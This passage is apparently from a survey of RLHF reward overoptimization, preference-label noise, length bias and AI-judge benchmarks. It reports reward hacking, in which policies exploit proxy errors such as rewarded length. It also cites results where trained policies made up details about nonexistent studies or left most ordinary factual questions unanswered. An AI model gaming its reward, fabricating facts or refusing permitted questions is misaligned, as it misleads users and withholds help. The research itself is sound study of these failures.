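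The gold reward falls only if the proxy becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the responses in the training pairs. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy learns to score longer answers higher. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in the pairs. Past some point the extra length stops helping, but the proxy score keeps rising.

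The KL coefficient $\beta$ controls how much the proxy's errors matter, because the ideal policy weights each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* shows that, in general, the effect of these errors grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens.

### Ensembles of small reward models

Combining several proxies should help if they make different errors. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, and the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model from *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), trained on human preferences. They ran each experiment with clean labels and again with 25% of the labels flipped, to imitate disagreement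 among human labellers.

Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same pairs with different random seeds. The experiments compared three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance. Suppose the five proxies score one response 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all score another 2.5. The first response has the higher mean, 3 to 2.5, because of a single outlier. The second has the higher lowest score, 2.5 to 2. The second also scores higher if the penalty is half the variance, because the first response's variance of 4 reduces its score to 1, while the second has no variance and stays at 2.5.

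With 44-million-parameter proxies and flipped labels, best-of-12,500 sampling led to overoptimization under the mean but not under the other two rules. All three ended with about 75% more gold reward than single proxies did on average. That percentage exaggerates the gain because it depends on where the reward scale's zero lies. The ensembles' responses had higher gold scores than the single proxies' on about 58% of prompts. With 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, the ensembles using the mean or the variance penalty did so on 72% to 74%.

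The PPO results have more practical value. With flipped labels, a single proxy needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to keep gold reward from falling, and a penalty that strong removed much of the gain. With either of the two cautious rules, a penalty of 0.01 was enough and removed little of the gain. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall in gold reward in another model family, OPT, with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. It also showed that the method can use fewer resources, since one reward model with three output layers reached gold scores similar to those of three separate models.

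Averaging an ensemble of five reward models cuts the variance of their independent errors to a fifth, but doesn't remove an error that they all share. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles whose members were pretrained separately generalised better than ensembles whose members differed only in the seed of the final training stage, as Coste and colleagues' did. Even with separate pretraining, some reward hacking remained because all the members made similar errors.

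### The same curve under DPO

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO is prone to overoptimization even though it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using 92,000 preference pairs. They compared DPO with IPO and SLiC, which use the same margin in different losses. IPO pulls the margin towards a fixed target, and SLiC stops widening it once it reaches 1.

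These experiments used GPT-4 as the judge in place of a gold reward model, scoring each policy by how often its summaries beat those in the dataset. For all three methods, this win rate rose with KL and then fell. Correcting for length changed the shape of the curve but didn't remove the fall. With a weak KL constraint, most runs did best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and began to decline almost at once, while the 6.9-billion one showed little or no decline under IPO. In comparisons at the 1-billion size, a method may therefore look poor only because it was trained too long.

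Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-N formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore show that win rates rise and then fall, but not which formula best describes the curve. Each win rate came from only 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about three percentage points, so the pattern across many runs is stronger evidence than any one peak.

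DPO, which trains without a separate reward model, can shift probability to responses that no labeller has seen. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, to which the reference model assigns equal probability, and the training data contain one label preferring A to B and one preferring B to A. The DPO loss is lowest when A and B are equally probable. A policy that gives them 50% each minimises the loss, but so does one that gives them 1% each and gives 98% to C, which no labeller has seen. The pairs in a real dataset cover a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so probability can move to a great many untested ones.

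### How much preference data buys

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias addressed the missing formula for data in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They studied how much gold reward a given number of comparisons can yield, and how far, measured in KL, it makes sense to optimize against a proxy trained with them.

Their theory is a simple selection problem. There is a large pool of possible responses, and the gold reward of each is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes each response in the pool a suitable answer with probability $p$. The policy sees $M$ comparisons, may move at most $K$ nats from a reference policy that knows nothing about the rewards, and picks a response. Its average gain over the reference policy is then at most

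$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof gives two upper bounds on how much the average reward can rise, and the lower one applies. The first comes from the KL budget. When responses are picked without knowledge of their rewards, those rewards follow the original bell curve. Shifting the whole curve upwards raises its average with the least KL divergence, and a shift of $s$ standard deviations uses $s^2/2$ nats. A budget of $K$ nats therefore allows a rise of at most $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations, however good the data.

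The second ceiling comes from the comparisons. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so picking one of those yields an average reward. At best, the policy finds the highest-reward response among those that the data cover and the prompt allows, and there are at most $2pM$ of these on average. The expected maximum of $m$ draws from a normal distribution is at most $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations above the mean. The extra 1 inside the logarithm accounts for the option of choosing an average response when none of the covered ones is better.

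With $p = 1$ and an ample KL budget, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the ceiling by 37%, from $3.77\sigma$ to $5.16\sigma$. The theory also implies that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of $M$. For best-of-N, doubling the comparisons therefore justifies roughly doubling the number of samples.

Aouad and colleagues prove that, with well-chosen pairs, a policy can come within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the ceiling when $K$ and $M$ are large. They choose about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compare each with every other, which gives a full ranking of those responses. With $M = 300{,}000$ comparisons, this ranks 774 responses. The same growth rate holds when the labels are noisy.

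### Testing the formula

The gold model in the experiment was a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia's Nemotron series, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Another Qwen3 model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which made 300 pairs per prompt. The proxies were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Each proxy was then tested on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. Its score was the highest average gold reward that best-of-N reached for any N up to 8,192.

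For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy with clean labels, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit this peak across ten values of $M$ with an $R^2$ of 0.992. The $R^2$ was 0.990 for a line in $\log M$, 0.803 for one in $\sqrt{M}$, and 0.571 for one in $M$. The data clearly rule out the last two, but a significance test found no difference between the first two. This is expected, because between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{\log M}$ differs from a straight line in $\log M$ by at most about 4% of the total rise.

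The larger proxies, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, give more support to the predicted form, and tests with clean labels favour $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ for both. The noisy experiments, which used only the two smaller proxies, are less clear. Drawing each label at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities changed 33.6% of the labels, and $\log M$ then fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy, with an $R^2$ of 0.954 against 0.951. There is good evidence that gains grow roughly with the logarithm of the data, but the exact square root is less certain.

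The theory also matches the experiments less closely than the fits suggest. Best-of-8,192 reaches a KL divergence of only 8.0 nats, which limits the gain to at most $4.0\sigma$ regardless of the data. The table gives the theoretical maximum gain for two values of $p$, in units of $\sigma$.

| Comparisons | $p = 1$, unlimited KL | $p = 1$, best of 8,192 | $p = 0.005$, best of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
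| 600 | 3.77 | 3.77 | 1.97 |
| 1,500 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.35 |
| 30,000 | 4.69 | 4.00 | 3.38 |
| 300,000 | 5.16 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

With $p = 1$, the ceiling stops rising at about 1,500 comparisons, near the bottom of the tested range. It rises across the whole range only if $p$ is about 0.005 or less. $p$ is a simplified way to represent how well comparisons carry over between prompts, and nobody measured it. Actual gains can also keep growing after the ceiling stops rising, as long as they are below it. Taken literally, the theory allows almost no gain on the test prompts, since hardly any of their responses can have appeared in the training pairs. The proxies did well there because a neural network generalises from one response to similar ones, which the theory leaves out by treating rewards as independent.

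The experiment also increased $M$ by adding prompts. The smallest dataset covers two prompts and the largest covers 1,000, so the curve combines the effects of more comparisons and more varied prompts. It therefore doesn't show whether labeling more pairs for existing prompts would help.

### When a policy is trained

The 2026 scaling study selects among samples and trains no policy. Its second optimisation method reweights the 8,192 samples using the formula for the ideal policy, but this still uses only text that the reference model generated. PPO can move much further from the reference model. In the ensemble experiments of Coste and colleagues, some PPO runs passed a KL divergence of 150 nats, and the policies trained against a single proxy produced long and very repetitive answers. A scaling law from best-of-N may not hold at such distances.

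In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies using Qwen3 and Llama models with 1 to 2 billion parameters as both policies and proxies. They averaged two 8-billion-parameter reward models to get the gold reward. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning with a small KL penalty, the gold reward had levelled off but hardly fallen. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward, measured in standard deviations, had no matching gain in gold reward. They attribute the plateau to the penalty, which fits the earlier finding that a penalty acts like early stopping.

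More data helped here too. Under best-of-64 sampling, the unmatched share of the proxy's gain fell from 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 pairs to 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000.

A policy's behaviour can change greatly while its gold curve stays flat. Wang and colleagues asked the trained policies about studies, laws and towns that don't exist. Policies trained against the Qwen proxy made up details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95% before reinforcement learning. Those trained against the Llama proxy did so in only 17% and 30% of cases, but they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%. The prompts used for the gold curve rarely included such questions, so an average over them could not reveal either problem.

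### The gold model is also a proxy

All of these experiments measure how a small reward model differs from a large one. They don't measure how the large one differs from people, which is a second source of overoptimization, and Gao and colleagues name this omission as the main limitation of their design. If people favour answers that merely look right, the gold model learns to favour them too, and it gives high scores to a policy that learns to produce them. Gao and colleagues also point out that reward models' scores may be correlated with one another. If a proxy and a gold model share an error, a policy that exploits it raises both scores, and the results show this as a real improvement.

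Dubois and colleagues made a rare direct comparison between people and prompted language models as annotators. They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on labels from each and plotted win rate against proxy reward. When people did the labelling and judging, the win rate rose and then fell. When GPT-4 did both with a single prompt, the win rate never fell, and best-of-1,024 sampling looked much better than PPO, although people had preferred PPO. The decline reappeared when they used 13 differently prompted annotators and flipped a quarter of the training labels.

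Consistent labels can therefore make heavy optimisation look safer than it is. Coste and colleagues likewise found that, in best-of-N sampling, the fall in the larger reward model's score was hard to see until they added noise to the labels. But the score can also fall without noise, as it did in the original OpenAI experiments, where the labels were perfectly consistent.

With the noisy annotators, the simulation was good at ranking methods. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.94 with human rankings across the methods that Dubois and colleagues trained once with simulated labels and once with human labels. The simulation was much worse at producing a model that people liked. When people compared outputs with those of a fixed OpenAI model, PPO trained on human labels won 55% of comparisons. PPO trained on the noisy simulated labels won 43%, slightly below the 44% of the SFT model it started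 from.

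## Audits of helpfulness data: what the labels record

Training on human labels gave the better model in that comparison, but human labels also have faults. Most researchers who work with small models reuse a few public datasets rather than collect new labels. The labels in these datasets come from different sources and record answers to different questions.

### Who labelled what

| Dataset | Texts compared | Labeller | Question |
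|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, helpful part | Two replies from Anthropic's models | Crowdworkers | Which is more helpful and honest? |
| HH-RLHF, harmless part | Two replies from Anthropic's models | Crowdworkers trying to provoke harm | Which is more harmful? |
| TL;DR comparisons | Two summaries of a Reddit post | Human labellers | Which summary is better? |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Two people's answers to a Reddit question | Reddit users, through upvotes | None |
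| UltraFeedback | Four responses from different models | GPT-4 | How good is each on four aspects, from 1 to 5? |
| HelpSteer2 | Two responses to a request | Three to five people per pair | How helpful is each, from 1 to 5? |

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, commonly called HH-RLHF, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model, usually one with 52 billion parameters. At every turn they chose between two replies, and the conversation continued from the one they chose. In the harmless part they chose the worse reply, so training has to treat the other one as preferred. The paper reports about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.

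The crowdworkers who labeled Anthropic's HH dataset decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Anthropic selected them for the quality of their writing and did not screen them for the accuracy of their labels. It told them that lying isn't helpful but expected little fact-checking, and they often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. The dataset omits comparisons with the weakest level of preference and gives all the others equal weight. The helpfulness and harmlessness parts also conflict enough that a reward model trained on only one does much worse than chance on the other. Results on "HH" therefore mean little unless a paper specifies which part it used.

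OpenAI's TL;DR comparisons cover one task, summarising Reddit posts, with about 93,000 training pairs. Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) used no labellers; it pairs two answers to the same Reddit question and treats the one with more upvotes as preferred. In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the prompt for an AI judge on this dataset includes a note that people also upvote answers for being interesting or entertaining. An upvote therefore measures popularity with readers, who may not have asked the question or tried the advice.

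*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 instead of people to label responses. It took about 64,000 instructions from six existing datasets and drew four models at random from a pool of 17 to answer each one. GPT-4 saw the four responses together and scored each for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written standard for every score. The average of these four scores served as the reward. GPT-4 also gave each response an overall score in a separate prompt. Reward models trained on the averaged scores predicted human choices on an unseen question-answering dataset 65.2% of the time, compared with 62.0% for those trained on the overall scores.

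In HelpSteer2, part of Nvidia's HelpSteer series, labellers rated each response separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the original release had about 10,000 pairs because it left out those with high disagreement. The full set has 12,000, and Nvidia has since released the individual ratings.

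Researchers still use the older human-labelled datasets. Han and colleagues used Anthropic's dialogues in 2026, and the 2025 audits below use HH-RLHF, TL;DR and HelpSteer2. But UltraFeedback's method of labelling with a strong language model has become the norm for DPO-style training.

### How wrong labels limit a test score

Suppose someone flips a quarter of a test set's labels at random. A perfect reward model then scores only 75%, because it disagrees with every flipped label. More generally, if the true accuracy is $a$ and the share of flipped labels is $q$, the measured accuracy is

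$$a(1-q) + (1-a)q$$

The first term counts correct predictions on intact labels, and the second counts wrong predictions that match flipped labels. With a quarter of the labels flipped, a true accuracy of 90% appears as 70%, and 80% appears as 65%.

Scores on HH-RLHF fall in this range. In a comparison by Cui and colleagues, the best reward model, with 70 billion parameters, reached 72.0% on the helpful part, and a model with 13 billion parameters reached 71.0%. A score of 72% would correspond to a true accuracy of 94% if a quarter of the labels were random errors, but only 72% if all the labels were correct.

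One clue to the real error rate comes from about 320 test examples that Anthropic's researchers labelled themselves. They agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time. If both groups make independent random errors at the same rate $e$, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.63$$

This gives an error rate of about 25%. The sample may have been unusually hard, since the reward model did several points worse on it than on the full test set. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites an agreement rate of 76% for TL;DR, which implies an error rate of 14% by the same calculation.

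*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a careless labeller as someone who sometimes flips a coin instead of reading the responses. Half of the coin flips come out right, so under this model a 25% error rate means that half of all labels were coin flips. Fatigue could explain some of these, but people who read both responses carefully can also disagree, and their disagreements also count as errors in the agreement rate.

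### Adding noise to find noise

Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels in several datasets and measured how much of its best accuracy each reward model kept.

| Reward model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% |

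These percentages understate the damage, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. A reward model that peaks at 65% and keeps 78.9% of that ends up at 51%.

Random flips do surprisingly little harm when the original labels are good. If a share $p$ of labels favours response A, flipping a share $q$ of them changes it to

$$p' = q + (1-2q)\,p$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.3$, 66% of labels still favour A. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A's lead in reward shrinks from 2.2 to 0.66. For this pair, the effect on the ideal policy is the same as raising the KL coefficient $\beta$ more than threefold. Random noise therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model without changing which response the policy favours, provided there are enough labels to detect the smaller lead.

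Flipping the same share of labels leaves less signal in a dataset that is already noisy. If 25% of HH-RLHF's labels are wrong at random, flipping 30% of all its labels would raise the error rate to 40%, compared with 30% for a clean dataset. The total is less than 55% because some flips correct existing errors. The factor $1-2q$, which scales the signal, would then be 0.2 for HH-RLHF and 0.4 for the clean dataset. Shen and colleagues also found that the reward models' predictions moved towards 50% faster with HH-RLHF than with UltraFeedback, and suggest that HH-RLHF's original labels may be noisier.

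This is a reasonable inference but not a measurement. Predictions also moved quickly towards 50% with a set of votes from the LMSYS chatbot comparison site, yet reward models trained on those votes kept 92% to 95% of their accuracy, about as much as with UltraFeedback. The two responses in an HH-RLHF pair also tend to be more alike, which makes them harder to rank even for a careful labeller.

UltraFeedback's advantage may also reflect consistency more than correctness. GPT-4 labelled the whole dataset, and any bias it applied consistently would look like clean data in this test. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) reports a separate check in which AI labellers agreed with domain experts about 64% of the time, compared with about 70% for human labellers.

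### Finding and flipping suspect labels

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for individual bad labels in the helpful part of HH-RLHF. An influence function estimates how the loss on a validation set would change if one training example were given slightly more weight. They trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B and built a validation set of 2,629 pairs in which the chosen response was both helpful and short. The training pairs that most increased the loss on this set were the most likely to reward length for its own sake. People then checked the 100 most suspect pairs and 100 random ones.

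| Pairs checked | Mislabelled | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most suspect | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

The method found mislabelled pairs more than three times as often as random checking did. Deleting every suspect pair would also discard many correct labels, so the method works better for choosing which pairs people should recheck.

The random sample is a better guide to the dataset as a whole. A perfect reward model would match the 69 correct labels and, by chance, about half of the 18 ties, for a score of 78%. This is close to the 75% implied by the agreement between researchers and crowdworkers. The sample has only 100 pairs, though, so the true share of mislabelled pairs in the dataset could plausibly be from 8% to 21%.

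A reward model can also relabel the data without human checking. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained one on all the human labels, then flipped the labels that differed from its predictions, which were 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with DPO on each version and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare the resulting models' responses with those of the SFT model.

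| Labels used for DPO | Win rate on HH-RLHF | Win rate on TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Human labels with disputed ones flipped | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o's labels | 49.2% | 59.2% |

Each win rate is based on about 4,000 test prompts, which gives a standard error of roughly 0.8 points. The gain on HH-RLHF is clearly larger than that, while the gain on TL;DR could be chance. With the original HH-RLHF labels, DPO barely improved on the SFT model. A researcher could easily blame DPO for that result, but much of the problem was in the labels.

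The gain from flipping doesn't prove that all the disputed labels were wrong. The reward model learns the dominant pattern in the data, so its scores also contradict careful labellers with unusual tastes. Claude's preferences may match that pattern, in which case flipping would raise the win rate even where the original label was a legitimate choice.

Xu and colleagues used the flipped labels as ground truth in their other experiments, where a reward model reached 91.8% accuracy on HH-RLHF. This isn't comparable to the 72% on the original labels, because a reward model had already changed the labels hardest to predict.

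### Disagreement that more labels won't remove

A misclick and a difference in taste look identical in a dataset that keeps one label per pair, so telling them apart requires several labels for the same pair. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper on variation among labellers, that better instructions and interfaces can reduce errors, but that legitimate disagreement should stay in the data.

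Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement between labellers in two datasets, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four labels each. They counted a pair as divergent when labellers preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. This was true of 24% of HelpSteer2's pairs and 39% of MultiPref's.

The researchers then looked for causes of disagreement in 50 divergent pairs from each dataset, allowing several causes per pair. Verbosity was the most common, contributing to disagreement in 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs and 38% of the MultiPref pairs. Format contributed in 32% and 20% respectively, ambiguous requests in 22% and 20%, and errors in the responses, which some labellers may have missed, in 24% and 14%. These are the researchers' own judgments on a small sample, but they suggest that carelessness didn't cause most of the disagreement.

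Collecting enough labels averages out random errors but not differences in taste. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short answer to a long one. More labels make the estimate of that 60% more precise, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts it into a reward difference of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability and $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy makes the short answer $e^{\ln(1.5)/0.1} = 1.5^{10}$, or about 58, times as probable as the long one. It gives the short answer 98% of the time, although 40% of people prefer the long one.

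Reward models don't reliably preserve even the 60:40 split. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's aggregated ratings. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points where labellers agreed and 1.22 points where they diverged. Those scores would push a policy nearly as hard on matters of taste as on questions where labellers agree.

Labellers can also disagree with themselves. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that labels often don't reflect genuine preferences. The researchers looked for people who rated the same or similar items differently in PRISM and PluriHarms, which use ratings from 0 to 100. One PRISM labeller rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. HH-RLHF and other common datasets can't be tested this way because the same person rarely rates the same item twice.

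In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Removing the most inconsistent labellers changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. The less consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, so their inconsistency didn't cancel out as random noise would. Part of this link may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. HH-RLHF's labellers compared replies rather than rating prompts, so the 18.6% isn't an error rate for that dataset. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering labellers this way would produce a better reward model.

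### Length as the main confound

A bias shared by most labellers is worse than random error, because collecting more labels averages out random error but makes a reward model learn the bias more precisely. The best-studied example is a preference for long responses. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of PPO's success came from length alone, using 7-billion-parameter Llama models and three datasets. WebGPT contains human comparisons of answers to questions, and Stack ranks technical answers by upvotes. RLCD uses prompts from HH-RLHF, but its labels are synthetic because a model wrote the rejected responses under instructions to be unhelpful.

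| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response was chosen | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Win rate over SFT, PPO with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over SFT, PPO with a length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The length reward depended only on the response's length. It was $1 - |\ell/L - 1|$, where $\ell$ is that length and $L$ is a target of 120 to 250 tokens, depending on the dataset. PPO with this reward had about the same win rates as PPO with a reward model trained on preferences, but the win rates came from simulated annotators built on language models, which may themselves favour longer responses.

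The labels mildly favour longer responses, and the reward models favour them much more strongly. On WebGPT, always choosing the longer response would beat guessing by 5.7 points, about half the reward model's 11.5-point advantage. Yet among eight responses to the same prompt, reward and length correlated at 0.72. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most pairs, and that their most confident predictions, including the wrong ones, usually favoured the longer response. Length is easy to detect, so a reward model can rely on it when other differences are subtle.

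PPO then increased the reward partly by making responses longer. On WebGPT, the average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2% of the gain in reward remained among responses of similar length. On Stack, 53% remained, possibly because answers were already near the length limit.

A common defense of length bias is that longer answers are often better because they contain more information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, using GPT-4 to both write and judge the answers. Pasting three copies of an answer together lowered its win rate, as did adding unrelated detail. Asking for a more detailed answer raised the win rate, and asking for a concise one lowered it. They conclude that length helps mainly by adding information.

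On WebGPT, Singhal and colleagues found that choosing the longest of eight SFT responses gave an average length of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%. The policy trained on the length reward averaged only 118 tokens but won 56% of comparisons, so training must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding and pushed the policy towards more descriptive answers.

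Still, the extra information in longer responses doesn't justify how strongly the reward models favour length. If information were the whole explanation, the human labellers in WebGPT should have preferred the longer response far more than 55.7% of the time. Hu and colleagues also tested GPT-4's preferences rather than people's, and they show an example in which GPT-4 chose the longer answer and people chose the shorter one. People also disagree among themselves about verbosity.

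Correcting the data for length sometimes helps. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so it had learned little apart from length. On Stack, the new policy wrote shorter answers than the SFT model and still beat standard PPO in 57% of comparisons. On RLCD, balancing barely reduced the correlation with length, and the resulting policy did worse than standard PPO.

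HelpSteer2 offers another option because it rates verbosity separately. Min and colleagues cite a set of weights for combining its ratings into one reward, including 1.04 for correctness and −0.33 for verbosity. A researcher with only one preference label per pair can't make this adjustment, but can train a second policy on a length reward as a useful check. If the second policy matches the main result, the experiment hasn't shown that the main policy learned anything from the labels besides length.

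### What a small model learns about instructions

A small model trained on these datasets mostly learns broad differences between responses, such as length, amount of detail, tone and willingness to refuse. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, selecting pairs with dissimilar responses often helped the 350-million-parameter reward model but made little difference to models with 1 billion or more parameters. The smallest model apparently needs obvious contrasts to learn from. Adding more pairs sometimes lowered the score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. UltraFeedback gave the best results on chat, and HH-RLHF gave the best results on reasoning, whatever the number of pairs.

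Part of what a reward model learns carries over between datasets. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model only on UltraFeedback, and it predicted 66.7% of the human choices in the helpful subset of Anthropic's data and 66.8% of those in TL;DR. Adding training data from both datasets and from SHP raised these figures to 71.0% and 74.0%. The added data probably improved the model's predictions of each group of labellers' particular habits as well as its predictions of quality in general.

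Preference labels rarely measure instruction-following separately from other qualities. Suppose a user asks for five tips in under 50 words. One response gives five good tips in 90 words, and the other gives four in 45 words. The label records which response won, but not which instruction each one broke. If both responses had broken the word limit, the label would still mark one as chosen. The Bradley-Terry formula can't correct this, because it models only how the two responses compare, not how good either one is.

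UltraFeedback includes a score for instruction-following, but averaging can hide it. A response that scores 2 for instruction-following and 5 for each of the other three aspects averages 4.25, while one that scores 5 for instruction-following, 3 for helpfulness and 4 for each of the other two averages 4. The first becomes the chosen response, and DPO trains the policy to imitate it even though it did not follow the instruction. Researchers who care mainly about instructions could build pairs from the instruction-following score alone, though they would still depend on GPT-4 to detect every violation.

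Most of these labels also cover a single response, while some instructions apply to a whole conversation. A user might ask for answers in French and then ask ten questions. UltraFeedback's labels cover one response to one instruction, so they can't show whether a model would still answer the tenth question in French. HH-RLHF contains longer conversations, but each label records only which of two next replies a crowdworker preferred, and a crowdworker could prefer a detailed answer in English to a less detailed one in French.

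## Tests of AI judges that score instruction following

Like preference labels, most scores researchers report for trained models mix instruction following with other qualities. These scores usually come from one of four benchmarks that use an AI judge, typically a version of GPT-4.

### From verdicts to a score

| Benchmark | Prompts | Baseline | Verdict on each prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
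| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 instructions | GPT-4 Turbo | Which response is better | Win rate |
| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn questions | None | A mark out of ten for each turn | Average mark |
| Arena-Hard | 500 user prompts | An early GPT-4 | Which response is better, on a five-point scale | Win rate |
| WildBench | 1,024 user tasks | Three models of different strength | Which response is better, on a five-point scale | Average reward, from −1 to 1 |

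The judge in AlpacaEval 2 reads a request and two responses in random order, then names the better one without giving reasons. According to *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), a model's score on each prompt is the probability the judge assigns to its response being the better one, so a 55% probability gives a score of 0.55. The win rate is the average of these scores over all 805 prompts.

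With MT-Bench, a judge can score a response without comparing it to another. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, wrote ten two-turn questions in each of eight categories, such as writing, mathematics and coding. The second turn often adds an instruction. In one question, the model writes a travel post about Hawaii, then must rewrite it so that every sentence starts with A. Scoring responses one at a time takes little compute and avoids order effects, but it can miss subtle differences between two models.

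Arena-Hard consists of 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people put the same request to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, selected the prompts from 200,000 such requests, choosing ones that GPT-4 Turbo rated highly for qualities such as complexity and specificity. For each prompt, an AI judge writes its own answer, then compares two models' responses. Judges tend to favour the response they see first, so the judge compares each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. A Bradley-Terry model converts the resulting 1,000 verdicts into a win rate.

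A judge is harder to mislead when it writes its own answer first. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions in both orders. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. The number fell to 6 when it solved the problem before judging, and to 3 when its prompt included a solution it had written separately.

*WildBench* gives the judge a checklist of five to ten questions for each task. One user wanted an essay of more than 1,200 words on a G20 summit, with poetic language and references to ancient Indian history, and the checklist has a question for each of these requirements. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) built the checklists with GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus and then reviewed them by hand. A response earns 1 point if it is much better than the one it is compared with, 0.5 if it is slightly better and 0 for a tie,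 and losses count as negative. Of the four benchmarks, WildBench comes closest to testing instruction following directly, though the judge has to estimate a word count that a short program could compute exactly.

### Correcting for length

Three of the benchmarks offer a correction for the judges' bias towards long responses. The length-controlled win rate in AlpacaEval 2 estimates what the judge would have preferred if both responses had been equally long. Dubois and colleagues fit this formula to the judge's verdicts:

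$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\!\left(q + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta}{s} + g\right)$$

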